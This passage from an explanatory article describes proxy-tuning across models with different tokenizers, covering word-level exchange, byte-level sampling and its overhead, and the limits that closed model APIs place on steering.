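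Fei and colleagues avoid the problem by exchanging whole words. The small model writes a word, and the large model reads it as ordinary text and splits it into its own tokens. This let Llama-2 7B Chat guide Gemma-2 27B, a model from a different company. The pair solved 65.3% of grade-school math problems, compared with 48.5% for Llama-2 70B Chat. Fei and colleagues present this as a way to reuse an old guide with a new base model. Doing so saves a training run, but Gemma's own aligned version scored 85.4%, about 20 points higher than the pair.

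Another solution is to mix the models' predictions for the next byte instead of the next token. A byte is a letter or part of a character, and its 256 possible values are the same for every model. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get these predictions from a model that works in tokens. The program finds every valid sequence of tokens that matches the text so far, including sequences whose last token runs past the end of the text. It then groups these sequences by the byte that comes next and adds up the probabilities in each group.

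A program has to consider several token sequences because models are trained on text that is split in a particular way. After "Hello wor", OLMo2-1B gives the token "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005, since its training data never split "world" there. After "Hello" alone, it gives "world" a probability of 0.03. A program that considered only the first split would badly underestimate the probability that the letter "l" comes after "Hello wor".

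Hayase and colleagues list proxy-tuning between models with different tokenizers as one use of their program. It requires less extra computation than earlier exact methods, adding an average of 0.72 tokens for the model to process, compared with 2.09 for the next best. But generating text byte by byte incurs that overhead at every byte, so at around four bytes per token of English, each model would process roughly three extra tokens for every token of text. Rescaling after each byte instead of each token could also increase the approximation error of mixing, because it happens several times as often.

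Whoever runs the large model controls access to its logits. If the weights are downloadable, a developer can read all the logits, and open-source tools such as Hugging Face's Transformers library let a program change them before it picks a token. Keeping several models and their caches synchronized takes more work than changing the logits.

Closed models are much more restrictive. When Liu and colleagues used a small Llama pair to adjust GPT-3.5's answers to questions about recent news, OpenAI's API gave them log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. They therefore used multiple-choice questions, where only the letters A to D matter, and left out the 1.8% of questions for which none of those letters was in the top five. The API also couldn't continue a partly written response, because it always started a new turn in the conversation. They could therefore steer only one token,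 which ruled out tasks with longer answers.

A longer list of log-probabilities would only partly solve this. It would often be enough when steering moves a token from second place to first. But it would fail when steering must introduce something the base model would hardly ever write, such as an unusual answer format, because the program can't raise the probability of a token that isn't on the list.

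Even full logits would be awkward to use over the internet. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 2 bytes per logit, a 512-token response means sending about 131 MB. The program also has to send each chosen token back before the large model can continue. If every exchange took 50 milliseconds, waiting for the network would add about 26 seconds to the response. Companies also have a commercial reason to withhold full logits, which make it easier for a competitor to train a copy. Liu and colleagues urge model developers to share their output probabilities so that outsiders can adapt a model without seeing its weights. A company could offer much the same benefit by running the guide on its own servers, next to the large model, and letting customers supply the guide or set its strength.
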